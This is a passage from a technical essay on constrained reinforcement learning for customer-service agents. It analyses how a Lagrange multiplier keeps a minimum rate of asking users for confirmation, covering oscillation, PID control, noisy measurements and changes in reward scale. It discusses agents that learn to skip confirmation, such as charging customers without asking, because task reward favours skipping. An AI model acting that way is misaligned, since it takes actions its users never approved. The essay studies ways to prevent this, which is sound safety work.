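Setting a minimum rate of consultation also limits how often the agent fails to consult. For confirmations, such a failure means taking an action without asking first, which the task reward slightly favours. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited a costly action of this kind. They trained agents to handle complaints about food deliveries, such as cold or missing items. An agent could investigate, apologise or issue a voucher, and the target was to issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

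Their method, InteractCS-RL, uses simulated customers with 43 personality profiles drawn from real conversations. Some are patient and helpful, while others are hostile or insist on a full refund. Training uses GRPO with four attempts per customer, so there are no value heads. The score for each turn has three parts:

- the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation
- another language model's grade for that turn
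- a deduction of λ if the agent issues a voucher in that turn.

The program adjusts λ with PID control, a dual-update variant meant to reduce oscillation. The table shows the share of test conversations in which the agent issued a voucher.

| Model and customers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder | 77.5% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, easier | 75.4% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harder | 37.9% | 27.5% |
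| Qwen2.5-14B, easier | 29.6% | 28.7% |

Satisfaction rose in every case. With the harder customers, it went from 2.13 to 2.74 out of 5 for the smaller model and from 1.88 to 3.05 for the larger one. The smaller model still issued too many vouchers, clearly exceeding the limit with the easier customers. The test used a different language model to play the customers, which may explain part of the excess.

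Most of the smaller model's drop in vouchers would have happened without the multiplier. When Gao and colleagues trained it with no deduction for vouchers, its voucher rate with the harder customers still fell from 77.5% to 38.8%. The turn grades probably account for much of this, because they penalised vouchers that the agent offered before establishing the facts. The multiplier lowered the rate by another eight points. With a simpler way of adjusting λ, the rate was 34.5%. A fixed λ reduced it to 24.6%, but satisfaction was lower, at 2.52. A smaller fixed λ might have done better.

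The training curves are better evidence that the multiplier controls the rate. With a limit of 30%, the rate settled at about 28%, and with a limit of 20% it settled at about 20%. A ceiling on missed confirmations may not work as well, because vouchers are easier to count. The agent marks each one in its output, so the program doesn't have to judge whether the agent should have done something else. Even the smaller model also began with more than a fifth of its conversations free of vouchers, so training had plenty of examples without them.

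### Starting from an agent that never asks

An agent that never asks provides no examples of asking to learn from. Suppose the shop's agent files every return without confirmation. An accurate cost head then predicts a miss at every confirmation point, so the cost advantage is zero, and multiplying it by a larger λ still gives zero. GRPO has the same problem, because all the attempts in a group have the same number of misses.

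Asking very rarely is almost as bad. If the agent asks with probability p, the average push towards asking is proportional to p(1 − p)(λ − g), where g is the skipping gain. The table shows this push relative to its strength when the agent asks half the time, and the share of batches of 64 required points that would contain no example of asking.

| Rate of asking | Batches with no example | Push towards asking, relative to 50% |
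|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost none | 1 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 53% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 0.004 |

Meanwhile, with a floor of 90% and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 per iteration, so after 80 iterations it would be 7.2. If the agent then starts asking, λ will be far larger than necessary, and it can fall by at most 0.01 per iteration because the rate can exceed the floor by at most 10 percentage points.

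The usual solution is to fine-tune the model on examples of asking before reinforcement learning begins. Rajput and Vogelstein didn't need to, because their untrained model already asked often. Only 162 of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's 11,082 real training episodes needed exactly three questions, so they made another 18,600 by changing the list of possible items and the one the customer wanted. They used these only for fine-tuning. Without them, the fine-tuned model's average reward was 0.908 instead of 0.938.

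In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built their training examples from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They found the sentences where the model's uncertainty was highest and had GPT-4o-mini insert a question and a user's reply at those points. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the results, then trained it with GRPO and a simulated user. The reward included a bonus for helpful questions, but only if the final answer was correct.

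| Stage | Maths problems solved | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.7% | 22.9% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to ask the user questions but didn't make it more accurate, and its accuracy on maths fell. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy, and during it the average number of exchanges with the user rose from 1.22 to 1.80 on maths and from 0.32 to 1.29 on coding. Chen and colleagues report no run that used the simulated user without fine-tuning first, so the table doesn't show how much the fine-tuning helped.

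Other experiments made that comparison, with mixed results. In *UserRL* (2025), which trains agents to interact with simulated users, models that started from supervised examples did better after reinforcement learning than models that didn't. *InfoAgent* (2025) reports a similar result for an agent that searches for information. Without the examples, it made fewer tool calls and its reward barely improved. But in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), both versions were about equally accurate after training. The only benefit of the examples was preventing occasional collapses in which the agent produced garbled tool calls.

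*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that GRPO did better without supervised examples on a task that combines conversation with tool use. It suggests that the examples may have made the agent try fewer alternatives, and that GRPO then reinforced the agent's habit of repeating tool calls. These results are consistent with each other if supervised examples help mainly when the model rarely shows the behaviour by itself. The developer can use the rates measured before the baseline run to check whether the behaviour is rare.

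The content of the examples matters too. *ASTER* (2026) trained models to solve maths problems with tools. Examples with few tool calls led to shallow tool use that persisted through reinforcement learning, while including a modest share of examples with many calls led to sustained use. By analogy, an agent that has only seen examples with one question may not learn to ask a second. *AgentAsk* (2025), in which AI agents ask each other for clarification, uses examples that record whether to ask, whom to ask and what to ask. A developer using a floor would also want examples where the agent rightly goes ahead without asking, so it doesn't learn to ask every time.

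Examples of asking for permission need a different source from the one Chen and colleagues used, because a model's uncertainty and information gain are both poor guides to where the agent needs confirmation. The developer could take complete conversations and insert a permission request and the customer's reply before every tool call that requires approval. The customer should refuse in some of these examples, and the agent should then drop the action.

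Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep asking. In the GRPO run, the agent stopped asking second questions. The floor should therefore apply from the first iteration, so that λ starts to rise as soon as the rate drops below the minimum, while there are still questions to reinforce. For the same reason, a developer who has done an unconstrained baseline run should start the constrained run with the model from before that run, not its final checkpoint, because by then the agent may hardly ask at all.

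## Keeping the multiplier from oscillating

The consultation rate tends to oscillate around the floor, so the released agent's rate can depend on when training stops. The rate oscillates because the dual update adds up past violations, and developers can reduce the swings in several ways.

### Why the rate overshoots

As long as λ stays above zero, its value after t batches is

λ_t = λ_0 + η × (sum of ρ − q over all batches so far)

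Engineers call this an integral controller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillation to a lag, since the policy changes with every batch and the sum takes several more batches to catch up.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose every required point has the same skipping gain g, and the consultation rate q changes by λ − g per batch. If we treat the batches as continuous time, the two rates of change are

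q′ = λ − g and λ′ = η(ρ − q)

Differentiating the first and substituting the second gives

q″ + η(q − ρ) = 0

This is the equation for a weight on a spring without friction, except that the rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. The rate swings around the floor and never settles. With η at 0.1, a full swing takes 2π/√0.1, or about 20 batches. λ peaks as the rate climbs through the floor, and the rate peaks when λ has fallen back to g. The two curves are therefore a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) apart, as in the robotics task mentioned earlier.

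Stooke and colleagues give the general equation, following a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. If training minimises a loss f(x) and the constraint is h(x) = 0, the parameters x follow

x″ + A x′ + α h(x) ∇h = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²h

Here α is the step size for λ. The last term pulls x back towards the constraint, like the spring. The middle term acts as friction, and its strength, A, depends on the curvature of the loss and the constraint. In the simple model, task reward and the consultation rate are both proportional to the probability of asking, so neither has any curvature and A is zero.

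Training in separate steps can make the swings grow. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) works through a problem without curvature in which each simultaneous update of the policy and the multiplier moves both slightly further from the solution. With the numbers above, the swings would grow by about 5% per batch until the rate hit 0% or 100%.

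### A cycle that meets the floor on average

An agent that adapts fully to each new λ switches abruptly between always asking and never asking, rather than changing gradually. Suppose every required point has a skipping gain of 0.5, the floor is 90% and η is 0.1. The agent then always asks when λ is above 0.5 and never asks otherwise. λ rises by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after a batch in which the agent never asks, and falls by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 after a batch in which it always asks.

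| Checkpoint | λ | What the agent does | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | never asks | +0.09 |
| 2 | 0.59 | always asks | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.58 | always asks | −0.01 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.57 down to 0.51 | always asks | −0.01 each |
| 11 | 0.50 | never asks | +0.09 |

From then on the cycle repeats. Nine checkpoints in ten always ask and one never does, so their average asking rate is exactly 90%. But no single checkpoint asks 90% of the time, and a developer who releases one at random has a one-in-ten chance of releasing an agent that never consults anyone. A smaller step size doesn't help. With η at 0.01, λ moves up by 0.009 and down by 0.001, so one checkpoint in ten still never asks.

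The best policy here asks at random 90% of the time, and a CMDP can require randomised policies like this one. No fixed λ singles out that policy, because even at 0.5 every rate from 0% to 100% scores the same. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn against treating a constrained problem as an ordinary one with λ fixed, even at its optimal value. This mistake is known as the "scalarization fallacy".

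Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods show only that a mixture of all the policies from a run comes close to the best reward and nearly meets the constraint on average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that using such a mixture requires storing every policy and picking one at random each time. In the example, a shop could pick one of the ten checkpoints at random for each conversation. Its overall rate would be 90%, but one customer in ten would get an agent that makes payments on her behalf without asking her anything.

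Developers normally release a single checkpoint, such as the last one, so they need a guarantee for an individual policy. Researchers call this last-iterate convergence. Li and colleagues say that the standard methods for constrained language-model training, including the multiplier method in Safe RLHF, don't provide it.

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a constrained problem with two actions, much like choosing between asking and continuing at one kind of required point. Their constraint is also a lower limit. A standard method kept oscillating, while theirs settled on a policy that met the constraint and earned the best possible reward.

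### Smoothing the agent's response

Lu and colleagues propose adding an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages the policy to keep some randomness in its choices. With the bonus, each λ has exactly one best policy, and a small change in λ changes that policy only slightly. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy, described earlier, has much the same effect.

If the agent in the last example has a charge of β = 0.01 and a starting rate of 50%, the earlier formula for the odds of asking gives a rate of 90% when λ is 0.522. When λ starts at zero and the agent adapts fully after every update, λ reaches 0.539 after six updates and the agent asks 98% of the time. Over the next four updates, the rate falls to 96%, 93%, 91% and 90%, where it stays.

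The charge has to be large enough for the step size. Near the floor, the rate changes by ρ(1 − ρ)/β for each unit of λ, and λ settles only if

η < 2β / (ρ(1 − ρ))

With η at 0.1 and a floor of 90%, β must be above 0.0045. Below that, the agent responds so sharply that λ keeps jumping past the right value. A smaller step size helps here, unlike in the example without a charge.

This calculation lets the agent adapt fully between updates of λ, which would be slow with a language model. Li and colleagues caution that the charge doesn't generally guarantee last-iterate convergence when the policy takes only a few steps per update of λ. Lu and colleagues prove convergence for a method with one policy step per update, but the guarantee is weak. Their bound implies that halving the error takes about 11 times as many policy updates, compared with about 4 times for methods that nearly solve the policy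 problem before each change in λ. An earlier method with similarly mild assumptions needs about 1,000 times as many to halve the error. These are worst-case figures for small or simple models, so they don't predict how long a language model would take.

Both Ding and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also stabilise λ directly by shrinking it slightly at each update. For a floor, the rule would be

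λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(ρ − q))

where μ sets how fast old violations fade. The fading leaves the rate a little low, because λ stops changing when ρ − q equals μλ. With λ at 0.5 and μ at 0.02, the rate settles one percentage point below the floor. Ding and colleagues note that a stricter constraint in training can prevent the final policy from violating the real one. In this case, a developer who needs 90% would train with a floor of 91%.

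When Lu and colleagues leave out the shrinking, they average λ over the run, fix it at that average, and train a policy from the starting point, keeping the entropy bonus. A developer could try the same with a consultation floor, but this would require a second training run. Without the entropy bonus, a fixed λ again produces an agent that always asks or never asks.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

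Stooke and colleagues reduce oscillation by letting λ respond to the current violation and its direction, as well as to the sum of past violations. They borrow the rule from PID controllers, which combine proportional, integral and derivative terms and are common in industry. For a floor, the rule becomes

- shortfall: Δ = ρ − q
- running sum: I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- fall since the previous batch: D = max(0, q_previous − q)
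- multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The proportional term raises λ as soon as the rate drops below the floor and removes that increase as the rate recovers. The derivative term responds to a falling rate even while the rate is still above the floor. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary dual update with K_I as the step size.

In the spring model, the proportional term supplies the missing friction:

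q″ + K_P q′ + η(q − ρ) = 0

The oscillation disappears when K_P is at least 2√η, or about 0.63 for η = 0.1. The running sum is still necessary, because with only the proportional term the rate would stop rising g/K_P below the floor. Su and colleagues' bonus has the same shortfall, since it is in effect a proportional controller on its own.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most tasks. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, and the robot still earned good rewards. In four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations across a wide range of K_I values, up to about 0.1. Above that, the running sum changed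 so fast that it dominated.

A large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes from one batch to the next and the robot earned less reward. The proportional term kept λ fairly steady, so the robot could keep learning its task. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the cost limit.

For robots, total violations during training matter because each one could damage the machine. Missing a consultation with a simulated user harms nobody, so a developer who sets a minimum consultation rate should care most about the released checkpoint's rate. Safety Gym's cost curves are encouraging here too, because the damped runs stayed near their limits.

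Researchers disagree about how easy the rule is to tune. Stooke and colleagues set the coefficients by hand and report that the proportional term made the exact value of K_I matter less. Zhang and colleagues say PID control is very sensitive to its coefficients and good settings seldom carry over to other tasks. Each group was presenting its own method, and a developer should expect to do some tuning.

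Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of outside disturbances to the rule, along with a target that moves gradually from the agent's current cost to the limit. They report 74% fewer violations in the best case on a set of safety benchmarks. They also give a minimum setting for the estimator that guarantees stability, but that minimum depends on how strongly the policy's costs can change, which a developer training a language model would have to guess.

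The moving target is easy to use without the rest of the method. If the agent starts at 60% and isn't already improving, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a temporary floor of

0.9 − 0.3(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

after t batches. With c at 0.1, the floor is 68% after 10 batches, 78% after 20, 87% after 40 and 89.5% after 60. The shortfall stays small throughout, so λ has less to add up before the agent catches up.

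In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) find that momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying earlier updates forward, doesn't stop λ from oscillating. They recommend a controller with proportional and integral terms, which reliably stabilised λ in their experiments. Momentum likely fails because it makes λ depend even more on past violations, when λ already depends on them too much.

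Li and colleagues and Ding and colleagues use a method called optimism, which has a simple interpretation in these terms. The program changes λ provisionally using the last batch's violation, updates the policy against that provisional value, and then redoes the change with the new violation. For a floor, while λ is above zero, the provisional value changes by

η(ρ − q) + η(q_previous − q)

from one batch to the next. This is the PID rule without its derivative term, and with K_P equal to K_I. Stooke and colleagues used a proportional term that was usually much larger, such as a K_P of 1 with a K_I of 0.01. Optimistic methods also correct the policy update in the same way, which adds stability, and both groups prove last-iterate convergence for them. For language models, Li and colleagues' proof guarantees only that the policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation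 errors and on what the model can represent.

### Noise in the measured rate

The calculations so far ignore the noise in each batch's consultation rate. In the earlier example, 1,000 episodes contain 400 required points, so a batch of 32 episodes contains about 13. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/13), or about 8 percentage points. More than a third of batches would have a measured rate below the floor by chance. An agent with a true rate of 80% would ask at all 13 points in about one batch in 18, and λ would then fall when it should rise.

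| Episodes per batch | Required points | Standard error at a rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 8.3 points |
| 128 | 51 | 4.2 points |
| 512 | 205 | 2.1 points |

The ordinary update handles this noise fairly well because it moves λ slowly. With η at 0.1, a typical error of 8.3 points shifts λ by only 0.008. The proportional term passes on much more of the noise. With K_P at 0.63, the same error shifts λ by 0.05, more than twice the 0.02 gain from skipping the confirmation in the first example. The agent would be pushed strongly towards asking in one batch and not at all in the next.

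Stooke and colleagues smooth the rate before using it in the proportional and derivative terms. For the proportional term, each new smoothed value is 95% of the previous one plus 5% of the latest measurement. If batches are independent, this cuts the standard error from 8.3 points to about 1.3, the same reduction as increasing the batch size to about 1,250 episodes.

But the smoothed rate describes the agent as it was about 19 batches earlier on average. This delay hardly mattered in Stooke and colleagues' longest runs, which had about 3,000 updates, but Rajput and Vogelstein's coding run had only 80. In the spring model, where a full swing takes 20 batches, smoothing this heavily would also remove most of the friction that the proportional term provides. A short run would need lighter smoothing and larger batches.

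If the agent's messages begin with a marker for asking or answering, the program could average the probability the model gave to the asking marker at each required point, instead of counting how often the agent asked. This gives a more precise estimate without more sampling, because it removes the randomness of each choice, though batches would still differ in which required points come up. The average also doesn't show whether the question that follows is a real consultation, so the developer would still have to count real consultations separately.

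Another option is to update λ only once every few batches, using the required points from all of them. Pooling four batches of 32 episodes halves the standard error, but the policy will have changed since the oldest batch was collected. Larger batches avoid this delay because the same policy generates all the episodes, and simulated users make extra episodes fairly easy to collect.

### Multipliers in language-model training

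There is less evidence from language models than from robots. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training models to write prompts that expose weaknesses in other models, limits how much gibberish those prompts contain. It warns that a badly chosen step size makes the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilizes training. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), λ rose while the model's cost was above its limit and fell once the cost was below it. That run began from a model already trained with λ fixed at 2 and lasted only 20 steps, probably too few to show whether the cost would rise again.

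*LACONIC* uses a multiplier, λ, to limit the average length of answers from models with 1.5 billion parameters. The usual cost is (L − B)/B, where L is answer length and B is the budget. This cost keeps rewarding shorter answers even when they are well within the budget, and early in training the model collapsed to extremely short, useless ones. The researchers instead set the cost to zero for any answer within the budget, and training remained stable. They kept the original formula for updating λ, so λ could still fall when the average length was below B.

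The early collapse didn't produce a lasting reduction in length. In later tests, the model trained with the original cost averaged 3,281 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, compared with 2,119 for the other model. It was also slightly less accurate, at 47.4% compared with 48.3%.

A consultation rate can't overshoot as far, since the agent can at most ask at every required point. A λ that is too high is more likely to cause needless questions. The agent may learn to ask whenever a situation looks at all like a required point, and the measured rate will stay at 100% while the agent becomes steadily more annoying to use. This would be visible in the log of needless questions.

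*LACONIC* also reports that λ controlled length well with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01. But the run with the largest step size had a lower cap on λ, which weakens the evidence that the method is robust to step size. Length is also easier to control than consultation, because every answer has a length, while many episodes have no point where consultation is required. Each required point also gives only a yes or no.

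The best direct comparison of update rules comes from Gao and colleagues' voucher experiment, where PID control brought the smaller model about four percentage points closer to its limit than a simpler update did. Chance differences between runs could explain a gap of this size.

### When the agent can't reach the floor

If the agent can't reach the floor, λ never stops growing. Suppose the floor is 90%, but the agent can recognise only 85% of the required points because the others look like ordinary steps. Even if it asks at every point it recognises, λ rises by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per batch. After 1,000 batches λ is 5, ten times the skipping gain in the example. The log shows λ climbing steadily while the rate stays flat, which distinguishes this problem from oscillation.

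A large λ can destabilise the policy update. Stooke and colleagues prevent this by dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of the update roughly constant. Roy and colleagues found that λ can also grow very large when the agent merely takes a long time to discover the required behaviour. Their solution works with several constraints. Each has an underlying number z_k, which the dual update changes, and the weights are

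λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + sum of exp(z_j) over all constraints)

The task reward gets the remaining weight, so the weights add up to 1. With a single floor, the penalty for a miss is exp(z − a₀) relative to the task reward. Roy and colleagues don't let z fall below zero, so this relative penalty is never less than exp(−a₀). If a₀ were zero, the penalty would always be at least 1, and an agent that gains 0.5 by skipping would ask every time, even with a floor of 50%. For the penalty to fall as low as 0.02, a₀ must be about 3.9.

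Normalisation keeps the update from growing too large, but it can't make the floor reachable. When λ is 5, Stooke and colleagues' version gives task reward only a sixth of the total weight, and that share keeps shrinking as λ rises. Advantage whitening can't make the floor reachable either.

If the developer then adds examples that teach the agent to recognise every required point, λ takes 450 batches to fall from 5 back to 0.5 at 0.01 per batch. With λ capped at 1, it would take 50. The developer could also reset λ by hand after fixing the problem.

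The theory gives some help in choosing the cap. Ding and colleagues use a bound on the best λ that requires a policy exceeding the floor by some margin ξ:

best λ ≤ (reward of the best policy − reward of that policy) / ξ

In the example with a skipping gain of 0.5, always asking exceeds the 90% floor by 0.1. It loses 0.5 in task reward per required point, while the best policy loses 0.45, so the bound is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is the correct value of the multiplier. In practice the developer doesn't know the best policy's reward and has to use the largest possible difference in reward. If that difference is 1 per required point, the bound is 10 for a floor of 90% and 100 for a floor of 99%. With a floor of 100%, no policy can exceed the floor, so there is no bound.

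*LACONIC* chooses its cap so that a correct answer, however long, always scores higher than a wrong one. The equivalent rule for consultation would score a completed task with every consultation missed above a failed task with none missed. In an episode with two required points and a task reward of 1, that means keeping λ below 0.5. But the agent in the example only prefers to ask when λ is above 0.5, so this cap would make the floor unenforceable. The developer may also not want this ranking. A long correct answer is clearly better than a short wrong one, but many shops would rather have an agent fail to file a return than charge a customer's card twice without her permission. In that case, the cap should be well above the largest skipping gain the agent is likely to meet, and the developer will have to revisit it if the task reward grows.

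## Testing whether the minimum holds as task reward grows

A multiplier that keeps the consultation rate at 90% can become too small when the task reward changes. This can happen in four ways:

- The developer multiplies every task reward by the same number.
- The developer raises the reward for some tasks only.
- The rewards stay the same, but the agent finds ways to gain more by skipping questions.
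- Someone trains the agent further without the constraint.

### Multiplying every reward by the same number

If the developer multiplies all task rewards by k, the Lagrangian becomes

k J_R(π) − λ′ (J_C(π) − d) = k [J_R(π) − (λ′/k)(J_C(π) − d)]

The expression in square brackets is the old Lagrangian with λ′/k in place of λ. The best policy is therefore unchanged, but the multiplier must be k times as large. Stooke and colleagues make this argument and add that, for training to proceed as before, the starting multiplier, its step size and any PID coefficients must also be k times as large.

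Suppose the gains from skipping consultation at an agent's required points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent asks wherever λ exceeds the gain, so its consultation rate equals λ, and a floor of 90% requires a λ of 0.9. If the developer then multiplies the rewards by 20, the gains run from 0 to 20, the rate becomes λ/20, and the floor requires a λ of 18. The table shows the results for several multiples, assuming that λ starts at 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the agent adapts fully after each update.

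| Reward multiple | λ needed | Rate at first | Rate after 80 updates | Updates to reach 85% | Long-run rate if λ can't exceed 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 18% | 76% | 133 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 9% | 54% | 278 | 90% |
| 20 | 18 | 4.5% | 33% | 567 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 1.8% | 15% | 1,434 | 20% |

Recovery is slow because λ must rise much further in steps of the same size. With a floor of 90%, it rises by at most 0.09 per update, so going from 0.9 to 18 would take 190 updates even if the agent never asked anything. A run as short as Rajput and Vogelstein's, with 80 updates, would end with the agent asking at a third of the required points.

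With λ capped at 10, a 20-fold increase in task reward leaves the consultation rate at 50% however long training runs. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that caps can hold a multiplier constant while the constraint signal is nonzero. The logged values of λ would then be flat, as they would be in a run that had settled.

A developer who knows the rewards are being multiplied by 20 can avoid the wait by multiplying λ, its step size and its cap by 20 at the same time. Changing only the step size and the cap would still shorten the wait a great deal, with the rate reaching 85% in 27 updates.

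The normalised multipliers that Roy and colleagues use would recover faster without any adjustment. Their penalty for a miss grows exponentially with the underlying number z, so z has to rise by only ln 20, or about 3, to increase the penalty 20-fold. In the example, the rate would reach 85% after about 63 updates instead of 567.

The rule that λ must grow by a factor of k assumes that every other term in the objective grows by the same factor. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy usually keeps a fixed weight, β. In the earlier example, with β at 0.01 and a starting confirmation rate of 95%, a λ of about 0.0125 held the rate at 90%. If the rewards grow 20-fold and β doesn't change, the gain from skipping confirmation rises from 0.02 to 0.4, and the λ needed is about 0.39. That is 31 times the old value, because the penalty that helped keep the confirmation rate high is now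 much weaker relative to the reward.

### Testing reward scale on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested the argument in Safety Gym by multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs learned very differently in the simplest task, with a point-like robot and a multiplier with proportional and integral terms. At a scale of 10, training proceeded as if the developer had divided the controller's coefficients by 10, and λ had not reached its full value by the end of the run.

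With only the integral term, runs with the same ratio of step size to reward scale had the same learning curves. The step size was 0.1 at a reward scale of 10, 0.01 at a scale of 1, and 0.001 at a scale of 0.1.

They then added a correction that removes the need to adjust the coefficients by hand. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's weights would raise a quantity fastest, and its length shows how strongly. Before combining the two gradients, the program multiplies the cost gradient by

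b = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

which makes it as long as the reward gradient. When the constraint binds at the best policy, the pull of the reward and the pull of the cost cancel. Once b has made them equally long, they cancel at a λ of 1, whatever the reward scale. With this correction, the runs were nearly identical across the whole hundredfold range. The correction also worked on a harder task with a four-legged robot.

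Another version compared how far training on reward alone and training on cost alone would each move the policy. It also worked, but the runs matched less closely.

For a consultation floor, gradient balancing would handle a uniform change in the rewards, but it would take more computation because the program has to calculate the two gradients separately. Balancing would also make λ less informative. In the example above, the developer can tell from λ's rise from 0.9 to 18 that the reward now pushes much harder against asking. With balancing, λ would stay near 1 and the change would appear in b, so the developer should log both.

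### Normalising reward and cost

Most code for training language models rescales rewards or advantages anyway, and the order of the steps decides whether the floor survives a change in reward scale. The program can normalise the reward and the cost separately and then combine them:

A_R/σ_R − λ A_C/σ_C

Here A_R and A_C are the two advantages and σ_R and σ_C their standard deviations in the batch. Or it can combine them first and normalise the result:

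(A_R − λ A_C) / σ_sum

If the rewards grow 20-fold, σ_R grows 20-fold too, so in the separate version neither the reward term nor the required λ changes. In the combined version, the reward term grows 20-fold while the cost term stays the same. Dividing both by the same number doesn't change their ratio, so the constraint has a twentieth of its former weight relative to the reward, and λ has to rise as in the table.

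Rajput and Vogelstein normalise the two advantage terms separately, so their cap of 10 would not have held the rate at 50%. They then whiten the combined advantage, which divides both terms by roughly √(1 + λ²) if the two are independent. Even at the cap, task reward keeps about a tenth of its original weight. Gao and colleagues add up satisfaction, turn grades and the voucher penalty before normalising. If they multiplied the satisfaction scores and turn grades by 20, λ would have to grow 20-fold for the penalty to keep its relative weight, but λ has a maximum.

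Even with separate normalisation, a run is still somewhat sensitive to reward scale. Rajput and Vogelstein's value heads learn from the squared error of their predictions, and this error also changes the language model's shared weights. With rewards 20 times as large, the squared error could be up to 400 times as large. The paper's code limits the total length of the gradient, so the value heads could leave little of each update for the policy until their predictions catch up. Dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their size before training the heads would avoid this.

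The larger drawback is that a given λ no longer sets a fixed penalty for failing to consult at a required point. With separate normalisation, the penalty for each miss is λσ_R/σ_C in units of task reward, and σ_C depends on the consultation rate. If the agent asks at a share q of required points, σ_C is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.3 at a rate of 90% and 0.5 at a rate of 50%. The same λ therefore penalises a miss 40% less after the rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, just when the penalty is needed, and the dual update has to raise λ to make up the difference.

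### Comparing the two orders in constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues tested this choice directly in GRPO. They show that normalising the weighted sum gives constraint k an effective weight of

λ_k × σ_k / σ_sum

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that constraint's cost in the group. The denominator contains every multiplier, so a change in one also changes the effective weight of the reward and of all the other constraints. A cost that varies little between attempts gets little effective weight, however large its multiplier.

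Suppose a shop's agent handles returns, and the multipliers give the confirmation constraint 95% of the weight and task reward 5%. The agent succeeds half the time, so a reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, which rises to 10 when the reward is increased 20-fold. The agent misses 10% of confirmations, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.3. In the weighted sum, reward contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the constraint contributes 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. An attempt's score therefore depends more on whether the return succeeded than on whether the agent asked for confirmation, even though the constraint has 95% of the weight. If reward and cost were normalised separately before weighting, they would contribute 0.05 and 0.95.

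Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while spending at most 1% of its time on lava and at most 1% low on battery. Across five seeds, normalising separately gave steadier training, and both rates rose towards 1% as the multipliers fell. When the weighted sum was normalised instead, both rates dropped to almost zero early and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and very noisy, and at one point the weights on the goal and the lava swapped.

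In a driving task, the same method was too weak rather than too strict. The model planned routes for a car and had to keep it on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. With the weighted sum, the multiplier for this constraint neared its maximum and the weight on the main reward neared zero, yet the model stayed below 99% and the car's progress along the route kept improving for a long time. With separate normalisation, the model began keeping the car on the drivable area within about 1,000 training steps.

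The last comparison used grade-school maths problems. The main reward favoured short answers, while a constraint set a minimum rate of correct answers. As with a minimum consultation rate, the reward works against the behaviour that the constraint protects.

| Test | Weighted sum normalised | Each part normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the drivable area, real scenes | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Stayed on the drivable area, synthetic scenes | 78.4% | 83.0% |
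| Correct answers, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Correct answers, 3-billion-parameter model | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Correct answers, 7-billion-parameter model | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate normalisation did better in every row, but neither version reached 99% in the driving test. The choice of algorithm also mattered. PPO-Lagrangian gave 89.1% correct answers with the largest model but only 64.2% with the middle one.

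Girgis and colleagues didn't multiply the rewards partway through a run, so their results don't measure recovery. The results show that a large multiplier isn't evidence that the constraint is being enforced when the program normalises the weighted sum. Girgis and colleagues also acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. For a developer who expects rewards to change, an effective penalty weight that drifts somewhat seems a smaller problem than one that falls to a twentieth of its value.

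### When only some tasks are worth more

A developer may raise the reward only for large orders or for customers who pay for faster service. The overall consultation rate can then return to the minimum while the agent still consults users too rarely on the tasks with the higher reward.

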